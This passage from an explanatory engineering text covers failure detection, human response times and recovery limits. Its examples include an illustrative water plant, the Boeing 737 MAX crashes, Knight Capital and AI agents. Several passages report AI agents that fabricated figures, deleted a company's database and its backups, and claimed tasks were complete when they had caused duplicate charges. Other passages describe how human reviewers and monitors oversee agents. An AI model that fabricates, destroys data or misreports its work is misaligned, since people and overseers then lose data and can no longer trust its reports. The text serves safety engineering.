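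An alarm can reach such percentages without being especially sensitive, because real failures are rare. Suppose the water plant's alarm gave one false alarm a day. With 52 real overdoses a year, seven out of eight alarms would be false. If the engineers lowered the setting so that the alarm sounded a minute earlier, but the extra false alarms made the operator a minute slower to respond, the handling time would still be 8 minutes. A trial of a new alarm setting should therefore run long enough for operators to get used to the false alarms, and measure handling time as well as detection time.

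### Failures that produce no evidence

A lower threshold doesn't help with a silent failure. If the monitor's readings are just as likely during the failure as in normal operation, every log-likelihood ratio is zero. A CUSUM designed for some other failure will go off only at its false-alarm rate.

In the AI system example, the alarm depends on the checker recognizing the errors. If the checker recognized only half of them, the observed error rate would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the first-order delay would double from 223 checks to about 450. If it recognized a tenth, the delay would be about 2,270 checks, and if it recognized none, no number of checks would be enough to detect the failure.

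Bajaj distinguishes two cases that need different remedies. In the first, the system's existing signals could reveal the failure, but nobody has installed a monitor for it. The water plant's drifting sensor may be such a case, because a monitor that compared pump speed with water flow might detect the extra pumping. In the second case, the existing signals can't reveal the failure. The drifting sensor would be such a case if the incoming water varied so much that the extra pumping looked normal, and the plant would then need a separate measurement of the chlorine. Bajaj's own example of the second case is a mistake in a widely used program for training language models. The usual measures of training progress looked healthy, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification.

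Dubey's tests included a failure of this kind, in which an agent made up a figure. The CUSUM score stayed flat because the agent's behavior was otherwise normal. A separate check compared the figures in the agent's answer with the data it had received, and caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey provoked. In a comparison that also covered other failures, a check that recalculated totals from the data caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and gave false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. Such a check only works when the right answer can be calculated from the data, so it can't replace the monitor for detecting, for example, an agent that keeps repeating the same step.

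The more often staff take a new measurement, the sooner they can find a silent failure. If the water plant's staff tested a sample in the laboratory every 12 hours, they would find the drifting sensor after 6 hours on average, plus the time the test takes. Sampling every hour would reduce the 6 hours to 30 minutes, still longer than the 12-minute limit. To catch the drift in time, they would need a nearly continuous measurement, such as one from a second sensor.

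## Allowing for the time the human supervisor needs

In the water plant's overdose, the alarm took 2 minutes to sound and the operator took another 6 to respond. A better sensor can shorten only the time to the alarm. If the design relies on the operator to stop the pump, its engineers also need a good estimate of the operator's response time, one that holds for a tired operator handling other alarms.

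### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

A supervisor has to notice the signal, diagnose the failure, decide what to do and act. Different conditions slow down each stage.

| Stage | Water plant (illustrative) | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Minutes 2 to 4 | Long quiet periods, other work, many systems to watch |
| Diagnosing and deciding | Minutes 4 to 7 | Several alarms at once, conflicting readings, an unfamiliar failure |
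| Acting | Minutes 7 to 8 | Controls that are far away, stiff or easy to use in the wrong order |

Supervising a machine makes its failures harder to notice. Bainbridge wrote that people can watch effectively for only about half an hour when little happens. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking down at a phone. *Human Factors and Safety Considerations for Automatic Takeoff Capabilities* (Fercho and Newton, 2026) reviews 14 studies on automatic takeoff in small airplanes. It lists lapses of attention, confusion about what the automation is doing and late responses among the risks when pilots switch from flying to supervising.

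They also found that pilots decided faster when a warning gave an instruction ("continue" or "reject") than when it described the problem ("engine failure"), provided the display also showed the reason. An instruction saves time because the machine has already diagnosed the problem, so it helps only if the diagnosis is right.

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, searched the literature for pilots' response times on behalf of the FAA. They found few, partly because manufacturers rarely publish theirs. The ones they found vary widely:

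| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| A command to avoid a collision, after 40 seconds' warning of the other aircraft | Less than 2 seconds |
| The same kind of command in an earlier study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| An alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| An autopilot that unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds on average, for the pilots who understood it |
| A bird strike that disables both engines | 35 seconds, as accident investigators assumed |

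The 8 to 11 seconds come from simulator studies in the early 1980s. Pilots needed 2 to 3 seconds to detect the alert, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to start doing it. Deciding took more than half the time, even though the alert was clear.

The 18-second average covers only 7 of the 16 pilots in the study, because the other 9 didn't work out what the autopilot was doing. When the researchers added a cue that showed the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded correctly and more quickly.

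### The 4 seconds assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX assuming that pilots would respond to a failure involving MCAS within about 4 seconds. MCAS is software that pushes the airplane's nose down when a sensor shows it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. It does this by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the original design, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

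The 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), a review by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains that test pilots often allow 1 second to recognize a malfunction and 3 more before they react. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in 4 seconds it would move a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. Moving the full 2.5 degrees that the final design allowed in one activation would take about 9 seconds.

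JATR found no studies to support the guidance. The 3-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. A manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than 1 second, so it could use the standard figure without evidence. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight, who expect nothing to go wrong.

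Boeing had its own evidence that 4 seconds might be too short. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in late 2012, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, giving about 4 seconds as the typical reaction time and more than 10 as a slow one, after which the pilot could no longer keep the airplane from going too fast. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about this.

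Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that he had always known the failure would be catastrophic if pilots didn't intervene. But the safety of the design depended on how many pilots would intervene too late. One slow response in a test can't show how common slow responses are, but it should have led to more tests, especially since airline pilots were likely to be slower than a test pilot.

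Boeing classified the failure as "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would respond in time. The FAA allows major failures to be about 10,000 times as probable as catastrophic ones. Assuming an optimistic response time therefore shortened the pilots' margin and also lowered the reliability that Boeing had to demonstrate for the equipment.

### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. All 346 people on board the two airplanes died.

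NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how, on both flights, a faulty sensor set off several warnings before MCAS activated. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns that the airplane is close to a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crews retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 or 10 seconds.

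The Lion Air crew countered MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheels, which move the stabilizer back. But MCAS started again 5 seconds after each correction if the sensor still showed the nose too high. This happened more than 20 times in 6 minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few. Each correction was prompt enough to contain the failure for a few seconds, but ending it required switching off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer.

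The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the motor off soon after the second activation. The airplane was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. Turning the stabilizer by hand gets harder the faster the airplane flies and the further it is out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the motor appears to have been back on, and MCAS soon pushed the nose down again. JATR recommended that the written procedure put more emphasis on using the electric trim before switching off the motor. Measuring only the time to the first correct action would have missed the difficulty that followed.

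A different Lion Air crew had survived the same failure in the same airplane on its previous flight. After several activations, the captain noticed the pattern and switched the motor off, then back on, and then off again when the problem returned. The crew finished the flight with manual trim. Only one of the two crews diagnosed the problem in time, so no single response time describes both.

In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it but didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots in the tests didn't face the shaking column and disagreeing instruments that these crews did. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions didn't adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the crews' manual, with the FAA's permission.

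After the first crash, the FAA estimated the remaining risk by assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. Even with that assumption, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if MCAS was not changed, or about one every two years. When the second crash came, three months after this estimate, the failure had occurred on three known flights, and two of them had crashed. If the 1% figure had been right, the chance of at least two crashes in three such flights would have been about 1 in 3,400. Three flights are a small sample, but the assumption looks far too optimistic.

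### Recommendations and the FAA's response

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond to it immediately and correctly. It also wanted better methods for checking such assumptions, and cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. JATR members wanted response times to be based on scientific studies, and wanted each manufacturer to justify the time it used for each failure. Test pilots would then wait the full time before recovering the airplane.

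Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) reports that a draft FAA review found Boeing had met all the certification requirements, but implied that Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about reaction times were faulty. The review was unfinished when the second airplane crashed. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged its assumptions were wrong. If the review was right on both points, better enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

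In December 2020, Congress passed a law that makes realistic assumptions about human response times a condition for certifying new airliners. Manufacturers must support their assumptions with test data, analysis or other technical validation. The condition takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review, and the law lets the FAA decide which regulations are necessary.

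An industry working group made its own proposals in GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). GAMA represents aircraft manufacturers. The group wants the industry to develop three methods:

- a way to document, check and trace assumptions about what crews will do
- a way to demonstrate realistic response times, covering both recognition and reaction
- a way to choose pilots who represent the people who will fly the airplane

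Manufacturers could still use a standard figure such as 3 seconds, but they would have to validate it in realistic conditions that include surprise. One advantage of the proposal is that manufacturers already own the simulators and much of the data. But they would also write the method for testing their own assumptions, so regulators would need to see the raw times as well as the conclusions.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event, which made the design less dependent on pilots reacting quickly. The FAA also promised to evaluate its rules, policies and industry standards for human-machine interfaces (FAA, 2022). In 2024 it replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments. In June 2026 it proposed a broader modernization of its airliner certification rules, which it expects to reduce costs and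 the number of exemptions.

JATR asked for response times based on studies, but five years later the FAA's reviewers found little evidence to base them on. Cardosi and colleagues also warn that the more specific a response time is, the less it applies to other situations. Engineers therefore can't expect to find the right response time in a table and have to measure it for the failure they are worried about.

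### Comparing the time available with the time required

Nuclear engineers have tried since the 1980s to calculate how likely a crew is to respond too late. One early method was the Human Cognitive Reliability correlation, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic developed in 1984. It starts with the median time a crew needs for a task and adjusts it for experience, stress and the quality of the controls:

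m = m₀ × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)

A factor K is positive if it slows the crew down and negative if it helps. The chance that the crew has not responded by time t is then

P = exp(−[((t/m) − C)/A]^B)

where A, B and C depend on the kind of thinking the task requires.

In the method's own worked example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew must shut it down by hand. Stress raises the median time by 28%, from 25 to 32 seconds, and the crew has 79 seconds available. The example treats the task as well practiced, which gives the result in the first row. The other rows give the formula's results for the same times if the task requires more thought.

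| Kind of task | A | B | C | Chance of responding too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well practiced ("skill") | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| Following a procedure ("rule") | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Working out a new problem ("knowledge") | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 13% |

In the table, putting the task in the wrong category can change the answer by a factor of 40, and the rules for choosing a category are incomplete. This is one of the main criticisms of the method. The answer is also very sensitive to the median. In the first row, raising the median from 25 to 40 seconds would raise the answer from 0.02% to 2%, and the example has no documented basis for the 25 seconds.

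Critics also objected that the method used the same curves for crews who never noticed a problem and crews who noticed it but responded slowly. The method didn't cover crews who responded quickly but did the wrong thing.

The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry research body, then timed crews in simulators and revised the method. The revised version dropped the three kinds of thinking and uses a lognormal distribution, with a spread σ that depends on the kind of cue the crew receives:

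P = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

This formula gave the water plant's 25% chance of an overrun, with a 12-minute limit, a median of 8 minutes and σ = 0.6. Analysts still need good estimates of the median and spread, which crew responses recorded since 2000 can help provide.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, treats the time available as uncertain too. If the water plant's time limit varied from case to case with a σ of 0.3 around 12 minutes, the chance of an overrun would rise from 25% to 27%. The method also calculates a separate probability that the crew fails even with enough time, for example because it misreads the situation. The two combine as

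P = 1 − (1 − P_time)(1 − P_other)

Suppose the operator misdiagnoses an overdose 2% of the time. With the 25% chance of responding too late, the total chance of failure is 26.5%. If the plant allowed hours for a response, the chance of failure would still be 2%. More time wouldn't reduce that, but better displays or training might.

### What the machine does if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep to their lane automatically while the driver does something else. When the driver must take over again, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car can begin a "minimum risk maneuver" 10 seconds after the demand began, or sooner after a serious failure. In this maneuver, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

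At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 meters in those 10 seconds, then needs at least another 9 seconds and 163 meters to stop. If the car can predict that the driver will have to take over, for example because the motorway is about to end, it has to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point without the driver's help.

Some drivers will miss the 10-second deadline, so it is not a prediction that they will all respond in time. NHTSA cited studies in which drivers needed about that long to return their attention to the road, and take-over times also vary widely in experiments with drivers. Drivers who miss the deadline end up in a car stopped in a traffic lane, which is dangerous, but less so than a moving car that nobody controls.

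More general UN rules for automated driving systems, drafted since Regulation 157, require the manufacturer to justify its design in a safety case. The safety case should likewise cover both drivers who respond and drivers who don't.

The water plant could use the same approach, with the controller stopping the pump itself if the operator had neither stopped it nor canceled the alarm by minute 10. The operator would have until then to decide whether a shutdown was necessary, and a slow response would no longer let unsafe water through. However, an operator who wrongly canceled the alarm would also disable this backup, so the cancel button would need careful design.

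### One supervisor over many machines

A supervisor who watches many machines can respond late even without being slow or inattentive, because a new alarm has to wait while the supervisor deals with the last one. Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the delay. If each alarm takes an average of S minutes of attention and the supervisor is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is

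wait = ρS / (1 − ρ)

This assumes that alarms occur at random, that the supervisor handles them in the order they arrive, and that the time each one needs follows an exponential distribution, so most times are short and a few are long.

Suppose the water plant's operator starts watching several similar plants. Each alarm needs 4 minutes of attention on average, and the water becomes unsafe 10 minutes after the alarm. These numbers are illustrative.

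| Alarms per hour | Time busy | Average wait | Pump still running after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2 minutes | 19% |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes | 43% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 61% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 85% |

Doubling the alarms from 5 to 10 an hour makes the average wait four times as long. When the operator is free a fifth of the time, most alarms already miss the limit, so that free time doesn't mean the operator can take on more plants. Handling the most urgent alarms first would help, provided the operator can tell which ones they are.

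AI companies could face the same problem on a larger scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI agents' work each week, chosen from those that automated monitors flag. If an incident produced 5,000 flagged records that all needed human review, clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. The agents could keep acting in the meantime and trigger more flags.

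Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company would speed up in an emergency but doubt whether that would be enough. People may be able to do many more than the 50 reviews they do now. If a review takes an hour, 125 people could clear the backlog in a 40-hour week. A large company might have that many suitable people, but it would have to find them, give them access and show them what to look for while the incident continued.

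The company also doesn't need to read every flag before it acts. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 flags would each make it clear what is happening. Reviewers who picked flags at random would reach the first of these after about 98 reviews on average, or two weeks at the normal pace. Containment could therefore come much sooner than the 100 weeks needed to clear the backlog. Two weeks is still a long time when an agent acts within seconds, so sorting the flags well could matter more than adding reviewers.

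Pausing the flagged agents until someone has looked at them would remove much of the time pressure, as the automatic stop does for the lane-keeping car. It would also delay their work. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so companies have a strong incentive to avoid more pauses. They could reduce the delay by pausing only agents whose next actions would be hard to reverse.

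### Specifying a human response time

"The operator responds in 6 minutes" is unusable as a requirement because it doesn't specify which operators it covers, under what conditions, or how often they must respond within that time. It could be true of only half of all responses, or only of an expert who was waiting for the alarm.

The conditions should include the time since the last real alarm, the supervisor's other tasks, and all the warnings the failure would set off. Boeing's tests left out most of those warnings. The specification should also state whether the supervisor knows a test is coming.

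The people tested should represent those who will do the job. FAA staff told Cardosi and colleagues that including pilots from foreign airlines would make test results harder to interpret, since the FAA doesn't control their training. A test with more varied pilots also needs more of them to show a reliable trend. But both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, and a test that excluded their pilots would not represent everyone who flies the plane.

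For example, the requirement for the water plant might be: "After an unannounced overdose alarm, at least 95% of qualified operators, including night staff and new hires, stop the pump within 10 minutes while working alone and handling up to five other alarms an hour." The design also needs a backup for the remaining 5%.

Any specification that relies on a person should therefore state a percentile, the conditions and the population, and never a single typical time.

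## Specifying recovery: containment, restored service and repaired damage

"The system must recover within 30 minutes" can mean that by then the harm must have stopped, normal service must be back, or someone must have repaired the damage. Suppose the water plant's staff also have to flush overdosed water out of a tank and finish at minute 90. The plant then meets the requirement if recovery means stopping the harm or restoring service, but misses it by an hour if recovery means repairing the damage.

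| End point | Water plant (illustrative) | Where its limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Pump stopped, minute 8 | The hazard: minute 12 |
| Restored service | Normal dosing, minute 30 | What customers can do without |
| Repaired damage | Tank flushed, minute 90 | The kind of damage, which may be permanent |

A safety requirement should specify containment, because containment must happen before the time limit. If it specified restored service instead, a plant that overdosed the water until minute 25 and resumed normal dosing at minute 30 would pass. That requirement would also pressure the operator to restart the pump before finding out what went wrong.

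### Safe states, and systems that have none

Containment is easiest to specify when the machine has a safe state, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. For a crane or a saw, this usually means stopping. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it has no safe state until it lands, and the Lion Air crew still had to fly the airplane each time they countered MCAS.

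Such systems need a way to keep operating for a while. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) calls this emergency operation, a mode that provides safety after the system reacts to a fault and until it reaches a safe state. It is for cases where the system can't reach a safe state directly or in time, or can't stay in one. The standard also limits the mode to an "emergency operation tolerance time interval", the longest it can last without an unreasonable level of risk.

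For example, an airliner that loses one of its two engines can fly to an airport on the other, but it no longer has a spare. If an engine fails once in 100,000 hours on average (an illustrative figure), the chance of losing the second one during a 3-hour diversion is about 3 in 100,000. Flying for 30 hours on one engine would carry ten times the risk.

The water plant's stopped pump is also a kind of emergency operation, and restoring service becomes a safety matter when the contained state is safe only for a limited time. Suppose the chlorine already in the water keeps it safe for 2 hours after dosing stops. The operator then has until minute 128 to restore dosing or close off the supply, and needs only until minute 30. The plant's safety requirement should therefore be that the pump stops by minute 12 and stays off for no more than 2 hours while water is flowing to customers.

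### Availability

The usual measure of restored service is availability, the share of time in which the system works as it should:

availability = time working / (time working + time down)

The water plant has 52 overdoses a year, each lasting 30 minutes, so it is down for 26 of the year's 8,760 hours and its availability is 99.70%. The drifting sensor adds 6 hours of downtime, which lowers availability only to 99.63%, even though this is the failure that makes the water unsafe. The time needed to restart dosing afterward would lower it slightly more.

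Availability also doesn't depend on when containment happens within an outage. If the operator stopped the pump at minute 13 every week and still restored dosing at minute 30, availability would be the same, but there would be 52 minutes of unsafe water a year. A high availability target is a reasonable promise to customers who want water, but it can't replace a time limit.

### Protective systems that seldom act

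A shutoff valve that closes only in an emergency may be stuck for months before anyone finds out. For such systems, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret it as both the average chance that the system can't respond when needed and the average fraction of a test interval during which it is down.

The second reading leads to the formula. In Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, unavailability is the failure rate times the mean downtime. A failure that shows up only in a test goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average, and the repair time comes on top:

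probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × (T/2 + R)

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, T is the time between tests and R is the repair time.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), from an industry group that promotes correct use of IEC 61508, has data for a valve assembly. It has 2.1 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, or about one every 54 years. With a test once a year and a repair time of 120 hours, the result is

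0.0000021 × (4,380 + 120) = 0.00945, or about 0.95%.

The valve would fail to close about once in 105 emergencies. This figure and those in the table include a tiny contribution from failures that the valve's diagnostics detect. The same data show what would reduce this failure rate.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One valve, tested yearly, repaired in 120 hours | 0.95% |
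| The same, repaired in 8 hours | 0.92% |
| The same as the first, but tested every six months | 0.49% |
| The same as the first, but the test finds only 85% of failures | 2.2% |
| Two valves, either of which is enough | 0.105% |

Faster repair hardly reduces the downtime, because 4,380 of the 4,500 hours pass before anyone knows the valve has failed. Testing the valve twice as often nearly halves the risk.

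The 85% comes from the Association's comparison of a valve's failure modes with a typical test. Staff close the valve, time it and inspect it, but don't check for internal leaks, which make up 15% of failures. A leak then remains until the valve is overhauled, which is 5 years on average if overhauls happen every 10 years, the interval that fits the Association's results. IEC 61508 groups protective functions into safety integrity levels, and level 2 requires the sensor, logic and valve together to have a probability of failure on demand below 1%. With a perfect test, the single valve's probability is just low enough for the whole function to meet that limit. If the test misses leaks, the valve alone exceeds it.

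Adding a second valve reduces the probability by a factor of 9. If the two valves failed independently, the probability would fall to about 0.012%. The Association assumes that 10% of failures disable both valves at once, for example because the same technician adjusted both wrongly, and these failures account for most of the remaining probability.

Lundteigen and Rausand also note that known downtime counts only if the plant keeps running during the repair. Shutting the plant down for those 120 hours would remove them from the calculation, but at this failure rate it would lower the probability only from 0.95% to 0.92%. The repair has little effect on the average because it seldom happens, but if the plant keeps running, it has no protection for 120 hours, and the staff know it. The specification should therefore set a maximum time for running without protection, in addition to the average.

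The formula doesn't suit a system that often has to act; the right measure for such a system is the failure rate itself. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the formula to at most one demand a year, and at most twice as many demands as tests. The water plant has an overdose every week. Suppose an automatic cutoff had the same failure rate as this valve and had to stop every overdose. Multiplying 52 overdoses a year by 0.95% would predict a miss about every two years. But the first miss would reveal the fault, and if the staff noticed and repaired it, each failure would cause only one miss, or about one every 54 years.

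### How long service may be down and how much work may be lost

Organizations that plan for disasters set separate limits for service and data. CMS's *DR Capability Considerations*, from the US agency that runs Medicare, defines four of them:

- The recovery time objective is the longest a system can be unavailable before the effects on other systems and on the organization's work become unacceptable.
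- The recovery point objective is how far back before the outage the recovered data go, given the latest backup.
- The work recovery time is the longest that checking the system and its data may take.
- The maximum tolerable downtime is the total outage the owner will accept.

If the water plant's owner accepts 8 hours without the records system, the staff have 6 hours to restore it, because they need the other 2 to check that the restored records are correct.

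The recovery point objective determines how often to make backups. If the plant backs up its records at midnight and the disk fails at 3 p.m., it loses 15 hours of records. It could lose nearly 24 hours of records in the worst case, so a nightly backup can't meet an objective of 4 hours. NIST's *RPO* defines the objective as the point to which data "must be recovered", while CMS describes it as the point to which data can be recovered. A specification needs NIST's definition, because the CMS one only describes the backups the organization already has.

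Both definitions count back from the outage, which works when the failure is obvious. Suppose a fault starts writing false readings into the records at noon on Monday and the staff notice at noon on Thursday. The last clean backup is from the start of Monday, so they lose 84 hours of records even though a backup ran every night. If the plant keeps only the last three backups, none of them is clean. The plant therefore has to keep its backups for longer than the longest detection time it expects. A failure can also destroy the backups, as happened when the agent deleted PocketOS's database and its backups, so the plant has to keep some of them where the same failure can't reach them.

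### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to US stock markets in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

The faulty code was an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the shares without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop if it ran. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting for switching on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the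 work.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. Fixing one server before the market opened would have prevented the loss, and the staff had almost an hour and a half to do it.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the position passed it, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

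The technology team then tried to find the cause while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Returning to the previous version is a common way to undo a bad software change, but the customers' orders still carried the reused setting, which activated Power Peg in the old code. Those seven servers could now fail in the same way as the eighth.

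The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, but the total also depended on the prices at which Knight could dispose of the shares it still held after the orders stopped. Stopping the orders was containment, while selling the unwanted shares and buying back those it had sold short was part of repairing the damage.

Disconnecting from the market would have contained the failure whatever its cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such incidents and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. When a firm is losing $10 million a minute, nobody should have to work out whether they are allowed to disconnect. The guidance could have been simply to disconnect when the account passed its limit and find the cause afterward.

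Knight could also have tested its recovery actions before it needed them. If the team had removed the new code from a test server and sent that server one of the new orders, they would have seen Power Peg start.

Recovery tests can cause failures. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with made-up data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A recovery test therefore has to include the return to normal operation, with someone checking that no test data or settings remain. Knight added such a check after the loss, but according to the SEC it didn't consider whether its systems could send other kinds of erroneous orders.

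To settle the case, Knight paid $12 million, a little more than its average loss in one minute. SEC (2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Effects that nobody can roll back

Knight's team could reinstall its software but not cancel trades already made. AI agents have the same problem when they send messages or make payments. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, sort the effects of an agent's actions into three classes, which need different recovery actions:

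| Effect | Example | Recovery | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A changed setting | Restore the old value | Whatever happened while it was wrong |
| Compensatable | A double charge | Refund it | The customer went without the money |
| Irreversible | A sent e-mail | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first one |

Wang and colleagues point out that a compensating action can itself fail, so someone has to check, for example, that a refund arrived. Their 95 failed runs can't show how often this matters, because the runs came from test environments and had no recorded effects on outside systems. Other researchers have tested this kind of failure by deliberately making an agent's requests fail.

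One common problem is a request that times out. For example, the agent asks a service to charge a customer and gets no answer. The service may have charged the customer, may never have received the request, or may still be working on it. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, but if it doesn't, the customer may never be charged.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, e-mail and similar tasks. When the service had made the change but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found no change, retried and caused a duplicate in 56% of cases.

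Better checking can't fully prevent duplicate charges. An agent that sees a timeout and then no charge can't tell whether its request was lost or is only late. If the request was lost, the agent has to send another to finish the job, but if it was late, it can still arrive after the second request and cause a second charge. Waiting before resending reliably prevents this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's tests with widely varying delays, even waiting an hour worked less well than changing the service.

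The change lets the agent attach an idempotency key, a label the service uses to carry out a request only once, however many times it arrives. When every service accepted such keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of cases. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. Wang and colleagues expected this kind of difficulty because an agent rewrites its request for each attempt, so a key calculated from the wording may no longer match. The software around the model should therefore create the key once and store it before sending anything.

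Keys help only where the service supports them. Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on 12 workflows in which a confirmation went missing. On tasks the agents could do without a fault, they recovered from the missing confirmation in 47% of runs. The rate was 43% with simple retries and 53% with keys, a difference that could be due to chance with so few workflows. But on the three workflows whose services honored the keys, every such run recovered. Stronger models would probably do better overall, since Li's best ones handled lost confirmations well.

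Refunds can hide duplicate charges from a test that checks only the final balance, because a customer who was charged twice and refunded once ends up with the same balance as one who was charged correctly. Li counts the double charge even if it was refunded. The agents' own reports were little help, because in 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A specification for recovery should therefore require a log of every outside effect, kept by the services or by software that the agent can't edit. After a failure, staff can use the log to mark each effect as reversed, compensated or permanent.

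### Returning to service in stages

Service can also come back gradually, which makes the end of the recovery time less clear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a return after the company saw unwanted behavior in a long-running model that staff were using internally. OpenAI took these steps:

1. It paused access to the model.
2. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, trained the model further and added monitoring that can pause a session.
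3. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.
4. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

The pause contained the failure without anyone having to understand it first, which Knight's team didn't manage. OpenAI used the replay to test the safeguards before relying on them. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong is weaker evidence than it would be for a machine that always behaves the same way.

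Because limited access is not yet normal service, a specification that allows a staged return should define how much service counts as restored and require a record of when each stage begins. At the water plant, the operator might restart the pump at a low fixed rate at minute 20, test the water by hand, and return control to the automatic system at minute 30. The recovery time would still be 28 minutes, but the town would have chlorinated water 10 minutes earlier. The specification should also define when the plant must return to the previous stage, such as when a hand test does not match the sensor reading.

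## Measuring the times with simulators and planted failures

The water plant's sensor drifts about once a year, so its engineers would need decades of real failures to measure how quickly supervisors respond, and each failure could send unsafe water to customers. They can get data sooner by causing failures on purpose, in a simulator or in live work.

### Designing the test

A test of response times needs these steps:

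1. Choose the failure types and situations, starting from the hazard analysis.
2. Write down which action counts as a response, what the time limit is and when a trial ends.
3. Recruit people who represent the supervisors who will do the job.
4. Give them their ordinary work and inject failures at times they can't predict.
5. Record every event on the timeline, using one clock.
6. Keep the people who never respond in the data.

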